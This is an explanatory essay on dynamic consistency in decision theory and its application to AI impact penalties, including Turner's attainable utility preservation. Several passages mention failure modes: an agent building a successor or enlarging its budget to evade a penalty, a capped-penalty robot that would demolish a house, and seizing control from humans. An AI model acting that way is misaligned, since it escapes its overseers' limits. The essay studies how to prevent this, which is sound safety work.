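The usual advice is to plan at the outset to stop at, say, setting 300, and then stick to the plan. White objects that this can't explain what goes wrong when a man who never made a plan ends up at 1,000. White proposes that the man should follow a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. On this view, past choices can limit what it is rational to do now even if the agent never committed itself to anything. An agent could end up in a similar position if its impact penalty ignored every change below a certain size. It could make a thousand changes just under the threshold and incur no penalty, whereas a penalty on the running total would include them.

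### When the past cancels

Whether an agent with an impact penalty needs to remember its past impacts depends on the shape of the penalty. Let $P$ be the total of the penalties it has already incurred, $F(p)$ the total that plan $p$ would still add, and $U(p)$ the plan's utility. If the penalty is a plain sum, the value of the plan is

$$V(p) = U(p) - [P + F(p)],$$

and the difference between two plans $p$ and $q$ is

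$$V(p) - V(q) = U(p) - U(q) - [F(p) - F(q)].$$

The past total $P$ drops out, just as past consumption does in Strotz's model. This also holds under uncertainty if the agent maximizes expected value, because the agent subtracts the same known number from the value of every possible outcome.

An agent with a plain sum therefore has ranking consistency whether it counts its past impacts or forgets them, but it has plan-value consistency only if it counts them. In the earlier plan that begins with opening a door, an agent that forgets the first penalty of 0.1 values the plan 0.1 higher once the door is open, and it could have foreseen this increase. Turner's 2018 formula avoids the increase by including a running total, PastImpacts. This total cancels out when the agent compares options only if the agent subtracts it from every option, including doing nothing. If the agent exempts some options,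 its ranking can change, as the kitchen robot's did.

Now let the penalty be a function $g$ of the total, so that

$$V(p) = U(p) - g(P + F(p)).$$

If $g(x) = x^2$, the penalties of two plans differ by

$$g(P + F(p)) - g(P + F(q)) = F(p)^2 - F(q)^2 + 2P\,[F(p) - F(q)].$$

The last term contains $P$, so the more impact the agent has already had, the more heavily any further impact counts against a plan. If $g$ is continuous, the past cancels from every possible comparison only when its graph is a straight line.

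For example, a robot can do a job worth 3 at step one, painting a hallway, and a job worth 2 at step two, drilling holes for a shelf. Each job has an impact of 1, and the penalty is the square of the total impact.

| Plan | Utility | Total impact | Penalty | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do neither job | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paint only | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Drill only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paint and drill | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

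The best plan is to paint and then stop. Suppose the robot reconsiders after painting the hallway. If it forgets the impact of painting, drilling seems to be worth 2 − 1 = 1, so it drills. If it remembers, it counts the penalty as rising from 1 to 4, so drilling is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and it stops as planned.

The forgetful robot fails the tests that economists developed for human planners. Its new plan contradicts its old one although it has learned nothing new. At the start, it would accept a loss of up to 1 to have somebody lock away the drill, whereas the robot that remembers would gain nothing from the lock. Foresight doesn't help the forgetful robot, because it will drill at step two whether or not it paints, so the best it can get is 1.

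Forgetting can also make an agent give up too early. Suppose the penalty is the square root of the total impact, so that each further impact adds less than the one before. Painting is worth 0.9 and drilling 0.6. Painting alone nets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, but both jobs together net 1.5 − 1.41, or about 0.09, so the robot plans to do both. After painting, the forgetful robot values drilling at 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and stops, which leaves it worse off than if it had never started. The robot that remembers counts only the 0.41 that drilling adds to the penalty, and finishes. Savage's car buyer judged the radio in a similar way, since another $93.85 seemed small on top of $2,134.56. Savage thought this was a mistake about money, but a designer might have good reasons for such a penalty. For instance, if a room is already a building site, a few more holes may not matter much.

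A cap on the penalty is different from a cap on the impact. If the robot may have a total impact of at most 1, a forgetful robot starts each step with a fresh allowance and exceeds the limit, while one that remembers keeps to it. If instead the penalty can never exceed 1, the robot that remembers reaches the maximum after painting the hallway. Further damage then adds no penalty, so it would demolish the house for any gain. The forgetful robot would still need a gain of more than 1, so the robot that remembers is more dangerous here, although it is dynamically consistent.

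### Al and Bill

The same choice between counting and forgetting the past arises when a society compares how well off people are. Miyagishima (2023), in *Time-consistent fair social choice*, describes two people of the same age. Al was born rich and wasted his wealth, while Bill was born poor but saved, and is now better off than Al. Should society take from Bill to help Al?

Suppose society always favors a transfer to whoever will be worst off from now on, regardless of the past. Miyagishima proves that this rule conflicts with time consistency if society also respects unanimous preferences. In a version of his example, Al consumes 20 this year and nothing afterward, and Bill consumes nothing this year and 10 in every later year. Both give each year half the weight of the year before, so Al's lifetime total is 20 and Bill's is 10. Next year, the rule favors moving 2 a year from Bill to Al.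 A time-consistent society must already approve of this transfer today, so it must prefer totals of 22 for Al and 8 for Bill to totals of 20 and 10.

The same totals can arise if both men consume 8 this year. If Al then gets 12 a year and Bill 2, their totals are again 20 and 10, and if Al gets 14 and Bill nothing, they are 22 and 8. Each man cares only about his own total, so society has to prefer the version in which Bill gets nothing. But from next year on Bill is worst off, and the rule favors giving him the 2.

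Miyagishima restores consistency by counting the past. His criterion converts each person's whole life, including past years, into an equivalent constant level of consumption, and society then tries to raise the lowest of these levels. Bill has the lower lifetime total, so society no longer takes from him to help Al. The past affects this choice because past consumption helps determine who has the lowest level. If society instead added up everyone's lifetime utility, the past would cancel, as it does in a plain sum of penalties.

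In this case, consistency leaves Al with nothing for the rest of his life. Miyagishima acknowledges that some people find it too harsh to hold Al fully responsible for his past choices. Proving that one criterion is consistent doesn't answer their objection, but it does show that they can't ignore the past entirely and also keep the other two principles.

### Keeping the total in the state

Engineers usually describe an agent's problem as a Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to each state. In the example with the squared penalty, the robot should drill at step two if it hasn't painted and stop if it has. But if the state records only the step and that the drill is available, the policy must assign the same action in both cases.

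The remedy is to make the accumulated impact part of the state. The robot can then work backward from the end, where it incurs the penalty. If it reaches step two with a total of 1, stopping gives it −1 and drilling gives it 2 − 4 = −2, so it stops. If it reaches step two with a total of 0, stopping gives it 0 and drilling gives it 2 − 1 = 1, so it drills. At step one, painting is worth 3 − 1 = 2 and not painting is worth 1, so the robot paints. When it recalculates at step two, it finds the same policy. The drawback is that the problem gets larger, because each original state becomes a separate state for every possible total.

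A designer can also apply the penalty after each action. If the total impact so far is $P$, an action with impact $c$ adds a penalty of $g(P+c) - g(P)$. Painting then adds 1, and drilling adds 3 after painting but only 1 otherwise. These added penalties sum to the penalty on the final total, so the agent's objective is again a plain sum and the agent can forget the penalties already applied. But it still has to know $P$ to calculate the next one.

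Osogami and Morimura (2015), in *When the optimal policy is independent of the initial state*, give a general condition under which past rewards drop out. Let $R_\ell$ be the reward at step $\ell$ of a process with $N$ steps, and let $f_n$ be the measure by which the agent judges a total at step $n$. The condition is

$$f_n\left(\sum_{\ell=0}^{N-1} R_\ell\right) = \sum_{\ell=0}^{n-1} R_\ell + f_n\left(\sum_{\ell=n}^{N-1} R_\ell\right).$$

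Past gains don't affect the choices of an agent that maximizes expected value, but they can affect those of an agent that maximizes its probability of reaching a target. For example, an agent that needs 10 should accept a certain 1 if it already has 9, but should prefer a gamble on 10 if it has nothing.

Remembering the total is not always enough. In 1996, the operations researcher Moshe Haviv found that in decision processes with constraints, the best policy may no longer be best when the agent recomputes it midway. Osogami and Morimura illustrate the problem with a traveler who wants the shortest expected trip while keeping the variance of the travel time at or below 360. Traffic is normal with probability 0.8 and busy otherwise, and the traveler finds out which after 10 minutes, on arriving at either of two junctions.

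The main road takes 50 minutes from one junction in normal traffic and 110 in busy traffic. A side road from the other junction takes 60 minutes in normal traffic. In busy traffic, it takes 70 minutes with probability 0.8 and 150 otherwise. The traveler can also cross from the side-road junction to the main road in 5 minutes. The best plan is to go to the side-road junction, then cross to the main road if traffic is normal and take the side road if it is busy. This takes 71.2 minutes on average, with a variance just under 360.

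Suppose the traffic turns out to be busy and the traveler recalculates at the junction. The variance of the side road alone is now over 1,000, which violates the limit, so the traveler crosses to the main road. The traveler also crosses in normal traffic. Whatever the traffic, a traveler who recalculates therefore reaches the main road through the side-road junction, which takes 5 minutes longer than going there directly.

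Remembering the 10 minutes already spent doesn't help here, because adding a constant to the travel time doesn't change its variance. The side road was acceptable at the start because the traveler would need it only one time in five. To stick to the plan, the traveler has to keep counting the normal traffic that didn't occur, as Machina's agent keeps counting the risk it has survived. Gul and Lantto describe the missing property. If a commuter's best plans are to drive in rain and bike in sunshine, or to take the bus in rain and walk in sunshine, then driving in rain and walking in sunshine should be just as good. Under a limit on overall variance, however, the best choice in one kind of weather may depend on the plan for the other.

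The same trouble can arise without any limit. Suppose the traveler minimizes the average travel time over the worst 20 percent of cases. This measure satisfies the equation above, so the 10 minutes spent cancel from every comparison. At the start, the plan to take the side road in busy traffic scores 96 minutes. At the junction in busy traffic, the side road scores 150, because the worst 20 percent of cases now consists entirely of 150-minute trips. Crossing to the main road scores 115, so the traveler switches to it. When the past cancels, an agent that maximizes expected value is guaranteed to keep the same ranking of plans, but an agent with a different attitude to risk may not.

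Osogami and Morimura prove that recalculating is harmless if the objective and the constraints each meet a condition. For the objective, if one plan is certain to look at least as good as another at the next step, and might look better, there must be some chance that the agent ranks it higher now. Expected value meets this condition. For the constraints, any policy that satisfies them now must also satisfy them later.

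A limit of 10 on the largest possible total impact meets the condition on constraints, because if none of a plan's possible outcomes exceeds 10 at the start, none will exceed it later. The total has to include past impacts, or the agent gets a new allowance of 10 at every step. A limit of 10 on the expected total doesn't meet the condition. For example, a plan that leads to a total impact of 4 or 16 with equal probability has an expected total of exactly 10, so the limit allows it at the start. If the agent learns halfway through that the total will be 16, the plan breaks the limit, even though the agent has followed the plan as approved.

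## 1973 to 2003: What belief updating must satisfy

An agent that maximizes expected value minus a plain sum of penalties, and remembers the penalties it has already incurred, still has to revise its probabilities as it goes. If it revises them badly, it may abandon its plans even though its goal and penalties stay the same. Philosophers and economists have worked out what these revisions must satisfy, starting from a short result in probability theory.

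### The law of iterated expectations

Let $X$ be any quantity that the agent wants to estimate, such as a plan's utility minus its total penalty. The agent knows that it will observe exactly one of $o_1, \dots, o_n$, each of which has a positive probability. The law of iterated expectations is

$$E[X] = \sum_i P(o_i)\, E[X \mid o_i].$$

The agent's current estimate equals the average of the estimates it might have after an observation, weighted by how likely it now thinks each possible observation is.

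To prove this, consider all the ways the world might be, and call each of them $\omega$. Conditioning on $o_i$ rules out every world in which the agent doesn't observe $o_i$, and divides the probability of each remaining world by $P(o_i)$. Multiplying by $P(o_i)$ undoes the division:

$$P(o_i)\, E[X \mid o_i] = \sum_{\omega \in o_i} P(\omega)\, X(\omega).$$

Each world contains exactly one of the observations, so adding up these sums counts every world once, and the total is $E[X]$.

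Suppose a robot assigns a 20 percent chance to a floor being soft. The penalty for crossing it is 0.6 if it is soft and 0.1 if it is hard, so the expected penalty is 0.2. The robot has a sensor that always beeps on soft floors and beeps a quarter of the time on hard ones, so the chance of a beep is 40 percent. After a beep, the floor is equally likely to be soft or hard, and the expected penalty is 0.35. Without a beep, the floor must be hard, and the penalty is 0.1. The average expected penalty after using the sensor is 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.1, which is still 0.2. The robot's estimate will probably fall, but the possible rise is larger, so the expected change is zero.

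The same holds for the value of any fixed plan or contingent policy, provided that $X$ is the same quantity at both times. This condition fails if the agent drops past penalties from the total or changes the scale of its penalties midway. Epstein and Schneider (2003), in *Recursive multiple-priors*, trace the dynamic consistency of expected utility to this law. They also cite a well-known converse, that an agent who maximizes expected utility in every situation is dynamically consistent only if it updates by Bayes' rule, which here means conditioning. Turner's 2018 proof relies on the law in its last step.

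Now suppose the robot overreacts to a beep and raises its probability of a soft floor to 80 percent instead of 50. Crossing has a utility of 0.6 before the penalty, and a detour is worth 0.2. At the start, the robot plans to cross even if it hears a beep, because the expected penalty would then be 0.35 and crossing would be worth 0.6 − 0.35 = 0.25. But after the beep it expects a penalty of 0.5, so it values crossing at only 0.1 and takes the detour. If it could foresee this, it would give up as much as 0.02 in utility at the start (0.4 × 0.05) to make the detour impossible.

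The law applies to expected utility. Other measures of an agent's values may change predictably even if the agent is consistent. In finance, people often state the value of a gamble as the sure amount they would accept in its place. If someone's utility is the square root of their payoff, an even chance of 0 or 1 has an expected utility of 0.5 and is worth a sure 0.25. Once they learn the result, the gamble is worth either 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, so its value is expected to rise by 0.25. *Time Consistency in Decision Making* (Cialenco, 2017) still lists such sure amounts among the measures that are strongly time consistent, meaning that if two payoffs are certain to have equal values later, they have equal values now.

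### Betting against a bad rule

The best-known philosophical argument for conditioning uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) recounts that Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such bets to argue that a person's beliefs at a single time should obey the laws of probability. David Lewis extended the method to changes of belief. He explains in *Why conditionalize?* (2010) that he wrote the argument in 1972 as a course handout because he thought it was well known but couldn't find it in print. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with credit to Lewis.

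The overreacting robot illustrates the argument. Before the robot uses its sensor, a bookmaker offers it two bets. In the first, the robot receives $50 and must pay $100 if the floor is soft, but the bet is off if the sensor doesn't beep. This is fair by the robot's own probabilities, since before using the sensor it puts the probability of a soft floor given a beep at 50 percent. In the second, the robot pays $12 for a ticket worth $30 if the sensor beeps, which is also fair because it puts the probability of a beep at 40 percent. If the sensor beeps, the bookmaker offers to cancel the first bet if the robot pays $80. The robot now thinks a soft floor is 80 percent likely, so it accepts.

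If there is a beep, the robot receives $50 and $30 and pays $12 and $80, so it loses $12. If there is no beep, it loses the $12 it paid for the ticket. An underreacting robot loses in the same way if the bookmaker takes the other side of each bet. The bookmaker needs to know the robot's updating rule but nothing about the floor.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* points out that the bookmaker can arrange a sure loss only if the agent has settled in advance how it will respond to each observation. Someone who forms a new opinion when the time comes isn't vulnerable, because nobody could have known which early bets to offer. A robot that runs a fixed program has settled its responses in advance, but it may still avoid the loss, as with other money pumps, by foreseeing that it would pay to cancel the first bet and refusing it.

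### Trusting one's later beliefs

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle about what people should think of their own future beliefs. He called it Reflection:

$$P_t(A \mid P_{t'}(A) = r) = r.$$

Under van Fraassen's Reflection principle, a person should think rain is 70 percent likely now, on the supposition that they will think so tomorrow. Their present probability should therefore be the average of the probabilities they might have tomorrow. Someone who is certain that they will condition on what they observe satisfies Reflection, by the law of iterated expectations. But the principle applies to everybody, including people who expect to change their beliefs in a worse way. According to *Reflections on reflection* (1994), van Fraassen supported it with a Dutch book argument across time, and David Christensen and others attacked it for its consequences.

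One kind of counterexample involves memory loss. Someone eating soup is certain of it, but knows that in a year they will have forgotten the meal and will judge how likely it was from how often they eat soup, say one day in ten. By Reflection, they should be only 10 percent sure that they are eating soup now. Another kind involves impairment. A guest at a party may foresee that by midnight they will be drunk and sure that they can drive safely, but this is no reason to believe it at eight o'clock. Van Fraassen (1995) observes that most of his critics' examples resemble the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, and defends a more general principle without relying on Dutch books.

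A bookmaker could still profit from the soup eater by selling them a ticket for $99 today that pays $100 if they had soup, and buying it back for $10 next year. The loss is predictable, but the soup eater's certainty today is reasonable, and next year's estimate may be the best they can make without the memory. Keeping a diary would help them more than lowering their confidence today. Similarly, the guest has a good reason to give away their car keys, even though their goal at both times is to get home safely. An agent that expects its sensors or memory to fail may therefore pass every test of stable goals and still want to restrict its later self.

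### Several probabilities at once

The law also assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event, but sometimes the evidence doesn't seem to support one. In a problem that Daniel Ellsberg made famous, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. A cautious agent might consider a set of priors, or initial probability distributions, and value each bet by its expected payoff under the least favorable one.

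In Epstein and Schneider's version, the agent's probability for blue ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, and blue and green together always have probability 2/3. The agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the ball is red or green and a bet that pays 1 if it is blue or green. Before seeing the ball, it will learn whether the ball is green. If it updates every prior by Bayes' rule, the values are as follows.

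| Bet | Value at the start | Value if green | Value if not green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red or green | 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |

The agent starts out preferring the bet on blue or green, because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3. Both bets win if the ball is green, but if the agent learns that it isn't, it prefers the other bet. The agent can foresee this, so at the start it would pay up to 1/6 for a contract that stopped it from switching.

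Each prior satisfies the law on its own, but the agent's valuation doesn't stick to one prior. The value of 1/3 in the last column assumes that few of the balls are blue. Yet the least favorable chance of getting to that column in the first place assumes that many are blue, because then few are green. No prior in the set combines the two assumptions. A set is rectangular if it contains all such combinations. When the agent will learn whether an event $F$ has occurred, this means that for any priors $m$, $p$ and $p'$ in the set, the set also contains

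$$m(F)\, p(\cdot \mid F) + m(\text{not } F)\, p'(\cdot \mid \text{not } F).$$

Epstein and Schneider prove that this kind of cautious agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. With a rectangular set, the agent can work backward from its later valuations, as an agent with a single prior can.

For the urn, the smallest rectangular set that contains the original priors lowers the initial value of a bet on blue or green from 2/3 to 4/9. The agent then prefers to bet on red or green from the start and never switches. However, the probability of red in this set ranges from 1/5 to 5/9, although the agent knows that exactly a third of the balls are red. Epstein and Schneider respond that the priors an agent uses to value bets can include some it does not think possible, but they accept that dynamic consistency is problematic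 in this example.

Whether a set is rectangular also depends on what the agent will learn. If it were going to learn whether the ball is red, the original set would already be rectangular. Epstein and Schneider find the condition natural when the uncertainty concerns one step at a time. In their example, a quantity goes up or down by one at each step, and the agent knows only that the chance of a rise lies in an interval. Any combination of chances from the interval is possible, so the set is already rectangular.

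Some later economists have tried to avoid the rectangularity condition or extend it. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism under Ambiguity*, describe the usual view that agents averse to unknown chances, like those with Allais's preferences, must generally choose between carrying out plans and looking only ahead. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find a similar condition for agents that don't focus only on the worst prior. Hill (2020) argues that the supposed conflict rests on a mistaken formal statement of dynamic consistency, and that a better one removes it. But according to Ekholm and Baker (2021), in *Multiple Beliefs, Dominance and Dynamic Consistency*, his solution also restricts which sets of beliefs an agent may have.

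Ekholm and Baker propose a less demanding rule and illustrate it with a laboratory that has two months to develop vaccines against an epidemic. After one month it will learn whether the virus is strain A or strain B. Two virologists disagree about the odds and about how well three vaccines would work. The manager rates each plan by the lower of their two estimates of the expected number of effective vaccines, then chooses the plan with the highest rating. Under this plan, the laboratory works on one vaccine in the first month and continues with it if the strain is B. But once the laboratory learns that the strain is B, one virologist expects 0.65 effective vaccines from continuing and the other expects 0.80, while both expect 0.70 from switching to a different vaccine. The same rule now favors switching. The virologist who gives the 0.65 estimate initially thought strain B only 10 percent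 likely, so that low estimate had little effect on the original choice.

Under the proposed rule, the manager rejects a plan only if some other plan is at least as good according to both virologists and better according to one. This leaves 7 of the 27 possible plans. If the manager follows one of the seven, the rule will never require a change later. If some continuation were better according to both virologists, putting it into the original plan would have improved that plan at the start, by the law applied to each virologist separately. An option that was rejected at first may become acceptable later, which Ekholm and Baker regard as a milder inconsistency because the manager can still carry out the original plan. The drawback is that the rule doesn't choose among the seven.

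### The absent-minded driver

The law can also fail for an agent with a single prior if the agent forgets what it has already observed or done. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar planning the trip home. The highway has two exits that look the same. The first leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0, and the second leads home, with a payoff of 4. Continuing past both leads to a motel, with a payoff of 1. At an exit, the driver won't remember whether they have already passed one, so they won't know which exit it is.

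If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, the expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it is 4/3. Now suppose the driver reaches an exit. Under this plan they always reach the first exit and reach the second two times out of three, so Piccione and Rubinstein assign a probability of 3/5 to being at the first and 2/5 to being at the second. The plan is worth 4/3 from the first exit and 2 from the second, which averages 8/5. The plan's value has risen even though the driver was certain to reach an exit and learned nothing by doing so. The plan also no longer looks best, because if the driver can choose a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, continuing with a probability of 1/3 is worth 9/5.

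The proof of the law fails here because "I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit" can both be true on the same trip, at different times. If a trip passes both exits, the driver might be deciding at either one, so the average counts that trip twice.

*The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) isolates this effect by removing the choice of route. A passenger sits in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. At the start, the chance of getting past both is 1/4. At an exit, the passenger can't tell which one it is, and the chance is 1/3. A $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car gets past both exits is therefore a bad purchase at the start and a good one at an exit. Yet planning to buy a ticket at every exit isn't a mistake, because it gains $5 on average. The passenger buys two tickets on trips that reach the second exit, where a ticket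 is a bargain, and only one on the others. In a second example, nobody faces the same decision twice, and ordinary forgetting raises the probability from 1/3 to 1/2.

Whether the driver is inconsistent depends on what a driver at an exit can decide. In Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation, the driver chooses one policy for both exits. The only policy such a driver would not want to revise is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth about 1.19 at the start. The best plan, continuing with probability 2/3, is worth 4/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry argue in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that there is no inconsistency, because the driver controls only the present action and should take the behavior at the other exit as given. If the driver follows the best plan at the other exit, leaving and continuing are both worth 8/5 at this one, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan.

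Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, reply that this assumption needs a defense too. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a single event when the same reasoning would apply at the other exit. Itzhak Gilboa, in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, prefers to reformulate the problem, treating the driver at each exit as a separate agent so that no one can face the same decision twice on one trip. Piccione and Rubinstein object that this by definition removes the driver's control over later exits. They agree that the driver should commit to the original plan, but say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox.

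In a blog post also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Wei Dai asks why the driver shouldn't just remember the best plan, or recalculate it at each exit, and carry it out. The driver can do this without estimating which exit they have reached. By contrast, several policies can pass the test that Aumann and colleagues propose, though only one of them is the best plan, and if the driver can't randomize, none passes. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs a variant with less orderly information in which even the best plan fails the test.

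Dividing each trip's probability equally among the exits it passes also keeps the plan's value at 4/3, but Piccione and Rubinstein show that these beliefs lead to bad bets. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a driver who always continues will pass one exit or two. With these beliefs, the driver would accept a bet at every exit that wins $1.10 if the road has one exit and loses $1 if it has two. The driver loses twice on the longer road, and so loses 45 cents on average. An agent that can't tell which step of its plan it has reached faces the same difficulty, which is another reason to record the step as well as the accumulated impact.

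### Consistent but mistaken

The law concerns only the agent's own probabilities, so an agent can satisfy it while being badly wrong about the world. Suppose the floor in the earlier example is soft and the builder knows it. The robot still gives a soft floor a probability of 20 percent and expects its estimate of the penalty to stay at 0.2 on average. The builder knows that the sensor will beep and that the estimate will rise to 0.35. The robot is still consistent, because after the beep it does what it had already decided to do. If it wrongly believed that the sensor beeped at random, its estimate would never move, and it would satisfy the law while ignoring every warning.

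The robot's errors may also form a pattern. If all the floors in a neighborhood are soft, a robot whose model treats each house as unrelated to the last will start again at 20 percent every time, and the builder will see it raise its estimate in house after house. To test the robot for time inconsistency, an observer therefore has to compare its later estimates with its own earlier forecasts, not with what happened to the floors.

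If the robot observes something it had given a probability of zero, Bayes' rule gives no answer, because conditioning would require dividing by zero. The law doesn't restrict what the robot believes next, because an event with a probability of zero adds nothing to the average. The robot might then reverse all its plans without violating the equation for plan-value consistency.

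## 2018: A penalty summed over steps and a proof of its consistency

In 2018, before proposing his own impact measure, attainable utility preservation, Turner listed the properties such a measure would need to be safe in an arbitrarily powerful agent. One was dynamic consistency, which he described in three parts. The measure should be part of what the agent wants, so that the agent has no incentive to circumvent it. The agent should expect to evaluate outcomes later the same way it does now. And the measure should penalize creating a high-impact successor as much as causing the impact directly, so that the agent can't avoid the penalty by building another agent to do the work.

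*Towards a New Impact Measure* checks Turner's proposal against this list and concludes that it has every property, with confidence ranging from "probably true" to "provably true". The proof of consistency concerns only the second part. Turner later stopped endorsing this way of grading measures. A commenter on the web forum LessWrong, where Turner writes as TurnTrout, had already pointed out that a constant penalty of 1.01 would have almost every property on the list. If every action except doing nothing carries this penalty and utility can't exceed 1, the agent is consistent but useless, because it never acts.

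### Attainable utility

Turner defines impact as a change in the ability to achieve goals. The ability that matters is people's, but this is complicated to model, so he uses the agent's own ability as a proxy. Let $h_{<t}$ be the history before step $t$, $a_t$ the action at that step and $o_t$ the observation that follows. The attainable utility of a goal $u$ after action $a_t$ is

$$Q_u(h_{<t}a_t) = E_{o_t}\Big[\max_{a_{t+1}} E_{o_{t+1}}\big[\cdots \max_{a_{t+m}} E_{o_{t+m}}[u(h_{t:t+m})]\cdots\big]\Big].$$

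Each $E$ averages over what the agent might observe at that step, according to its model of the world, and $m$ is the number of steps it looks ahead. The calculation assumes that the agent takes whichever action is best for $u$ at each future step. For example, if a robot's model gives a window's latch a 70 percent chance of working, its attainable utility for "the window is open" is 0.7, even if the window is shut and the robot does not plan to open it. Turner compares utility to the money a person has, and attainable utility to the extra money they could make within a year if they tried their best.

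Each goal scores histories from 0 to 1, and a history in which the agent has been off throughout scores 0. After a shutdown, the agent observes nothing more, so its attainable utility for every goal is 0.

The formula scores only what happens from step $t$ onward, which mostly separates an agent's abilities from what it did before. A commenter objected that a goal should be able to depend on the whole history. Under Turner's definition, a goal such as "press the button at least once" counts as unachieved even if the agent pressed it last week. The agent's main utility function $u_A$ does score the whole history, which matters for the proof.

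### Comparing partial plans

Suppose the agent is considering a plan that runs from step $t$ to step $t+n$. To isolate the impact of the action at step $t+k$, Turner compares two branches. In both, the agent has followed the plan up to that point. In the first it then does nothing until the plan's last step, and in the second it takes the action and does nothing after that. The penalty is

$$\text{Penalty}(h_{<t+k}a_{t+k}) = \sum_{u} 2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Big|E[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})] - E[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})]\Big|.$$

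The sum covers every goal $u$ that a computer program can calculate. Simpler goals have more weight because their programs have a shorter length $\ell(u)$. For a plan to open a door, walk across a room and sit down, the branches are as follows.

| Action | Branch without the action | Branch with the action |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | wait, wait, wait | open, wait, wait |
| Walk across | open, wait, wait | open, walk, wait |
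| Sit down | open, walk, wait | open, walk, sit |

The branch that includes one action is also the baseline that leaves out the next action, so the penalties measure a chain of changes from doing nothing to completing the plan.

Measuring the penalty at the plan's last step captures delayed effects but can miss effects that fade before then, such as a temporary improvement in the agent's own abilities. Turner therefore suggests also measuring attainable utility right after the action and using the larger of the two penalties.

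The imagined waiting affects what the agent does. In one of Turner's small grid environments, the agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. It delayed entering the dog's path until near the end of its plan. If it had entered earlier, the comparison would have included what happens when the agent stops there and waits. An agent like this avoids plans that would be harmful if interrupted, even if they are harmless when completed.

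Because of the absolute value, gaining an ability counts as much as losing one. Turner wants this because an agent that becomes better at achieving almost any goal has gained power. One commenter asked whether the penalty would be larger for seizing control from humans or for letting them put the agent in a box, since the box would take away most of its abilities. Turner replied that seizing control would be penalized more. The penalty always compares an action with doing nothing, so if the agent ends up in the box by default, going into it is no change.

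Turner also argues that every useful action incurs some penalty. His first theorem states that if an action changes the agent's attainable utility for its own goal, it also changes the attainable utility for some other goal. A reader found the proof unclear and suggested a simpler one, which constructs a goal that scores histories that begin with the action differently from those that begin with inaction. The simpler proof shows that some attainable utility changes, but not that the change is large.

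### The impact budget

A raw penalty of, say, 0.003 is hard to interpret. Turner's solution is a device that uses a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip when the agent sends it a signal. The penalty for sending the signal is the impact unit, and the designer chooses how many units, $N$, the agent may spend. The scaled penalty of the action at step $t+k$ is then

$$c_k = \frac{\text{Penalty}(h_{<t+k}a_{t+k})}{\text{ImpactUnit}\times N},$$

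and the agent scores the plan's outcome by subtracting all the scaled penalties from its utility:

$$u'_A = u_A - \sum_{k=0}^{n} c_k.$$

If the scaled penalties of a plan add up to more than 1, its score is negative, because $u_A$ is at most 1. Doing nothing scores at least 0, so the agent prefers to do nothing. Turner suggests starting with a small $N$ and increasing it slowly until the agent is useful. He also adds a penalty of 1.01 to any action that the agent expects to raise the impact unit, to stop it from enlarging its budget by making paperclips more impactful.

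His paint example shows the calculation on a small scale. The agent stands next to a bucket of paint and above a closet with a one-way door. It can knock over the bucket (which paints the square to its right), enter the closet for good, or do nothing. Its goal is for the square to be painted. The penalty covers four goals instead of all computable ones, each with a weight of 1/4. The budget $N$ is 1 and the impact unit is 0.5.

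| | Do nothing | Paint | Enter the closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable: square unpainted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent outside closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Scaled penalty | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

Painting makes one of the four goals unattainable, because the agent can't remove the paint. Entering the closet makes two unattainable, because the agent can no longer reach the bucket or get out. The agent paints the square and then does nothing.

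### A separate penalty for each action

Turner penalizes each action separately instead of comparing the whole plan with doing nothing and penalizing only the difference. His reasons are that this prevents the agent from offsetting its earlier impacts and ensures dynamic consistency.

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.3 for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt. Lifting the vase changes attainable utility by a scaled 0.2, and putting it back reverses the change. If the penalty compares only complete plans, "lift it and put it back" has no net impact and scores 0.3, while "lift it and leave it" scores 0.1, so the agent plans to put the vase back. But once it has lifted the vase, the comparison starts again from the new situation. Putting the vase back now carries a penalty of 0.2 and leaving it carries none, so the agent abandons its plan even though it has learned nothing new. The agent would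 be consistent if it kept the original comparison throughout, but it would then put the vase back.

With separate penalties, lifting the vase and putting it back incurs a total penalty of 0.4 when evaluated from the start, for a score of −0.1. The agent plans to leave the vase where it is, and still prefers this after lifting it. Turner shows more generally that no later action can reduce the total penalty, because each term in the sum is an absolute value and so can't be negative.

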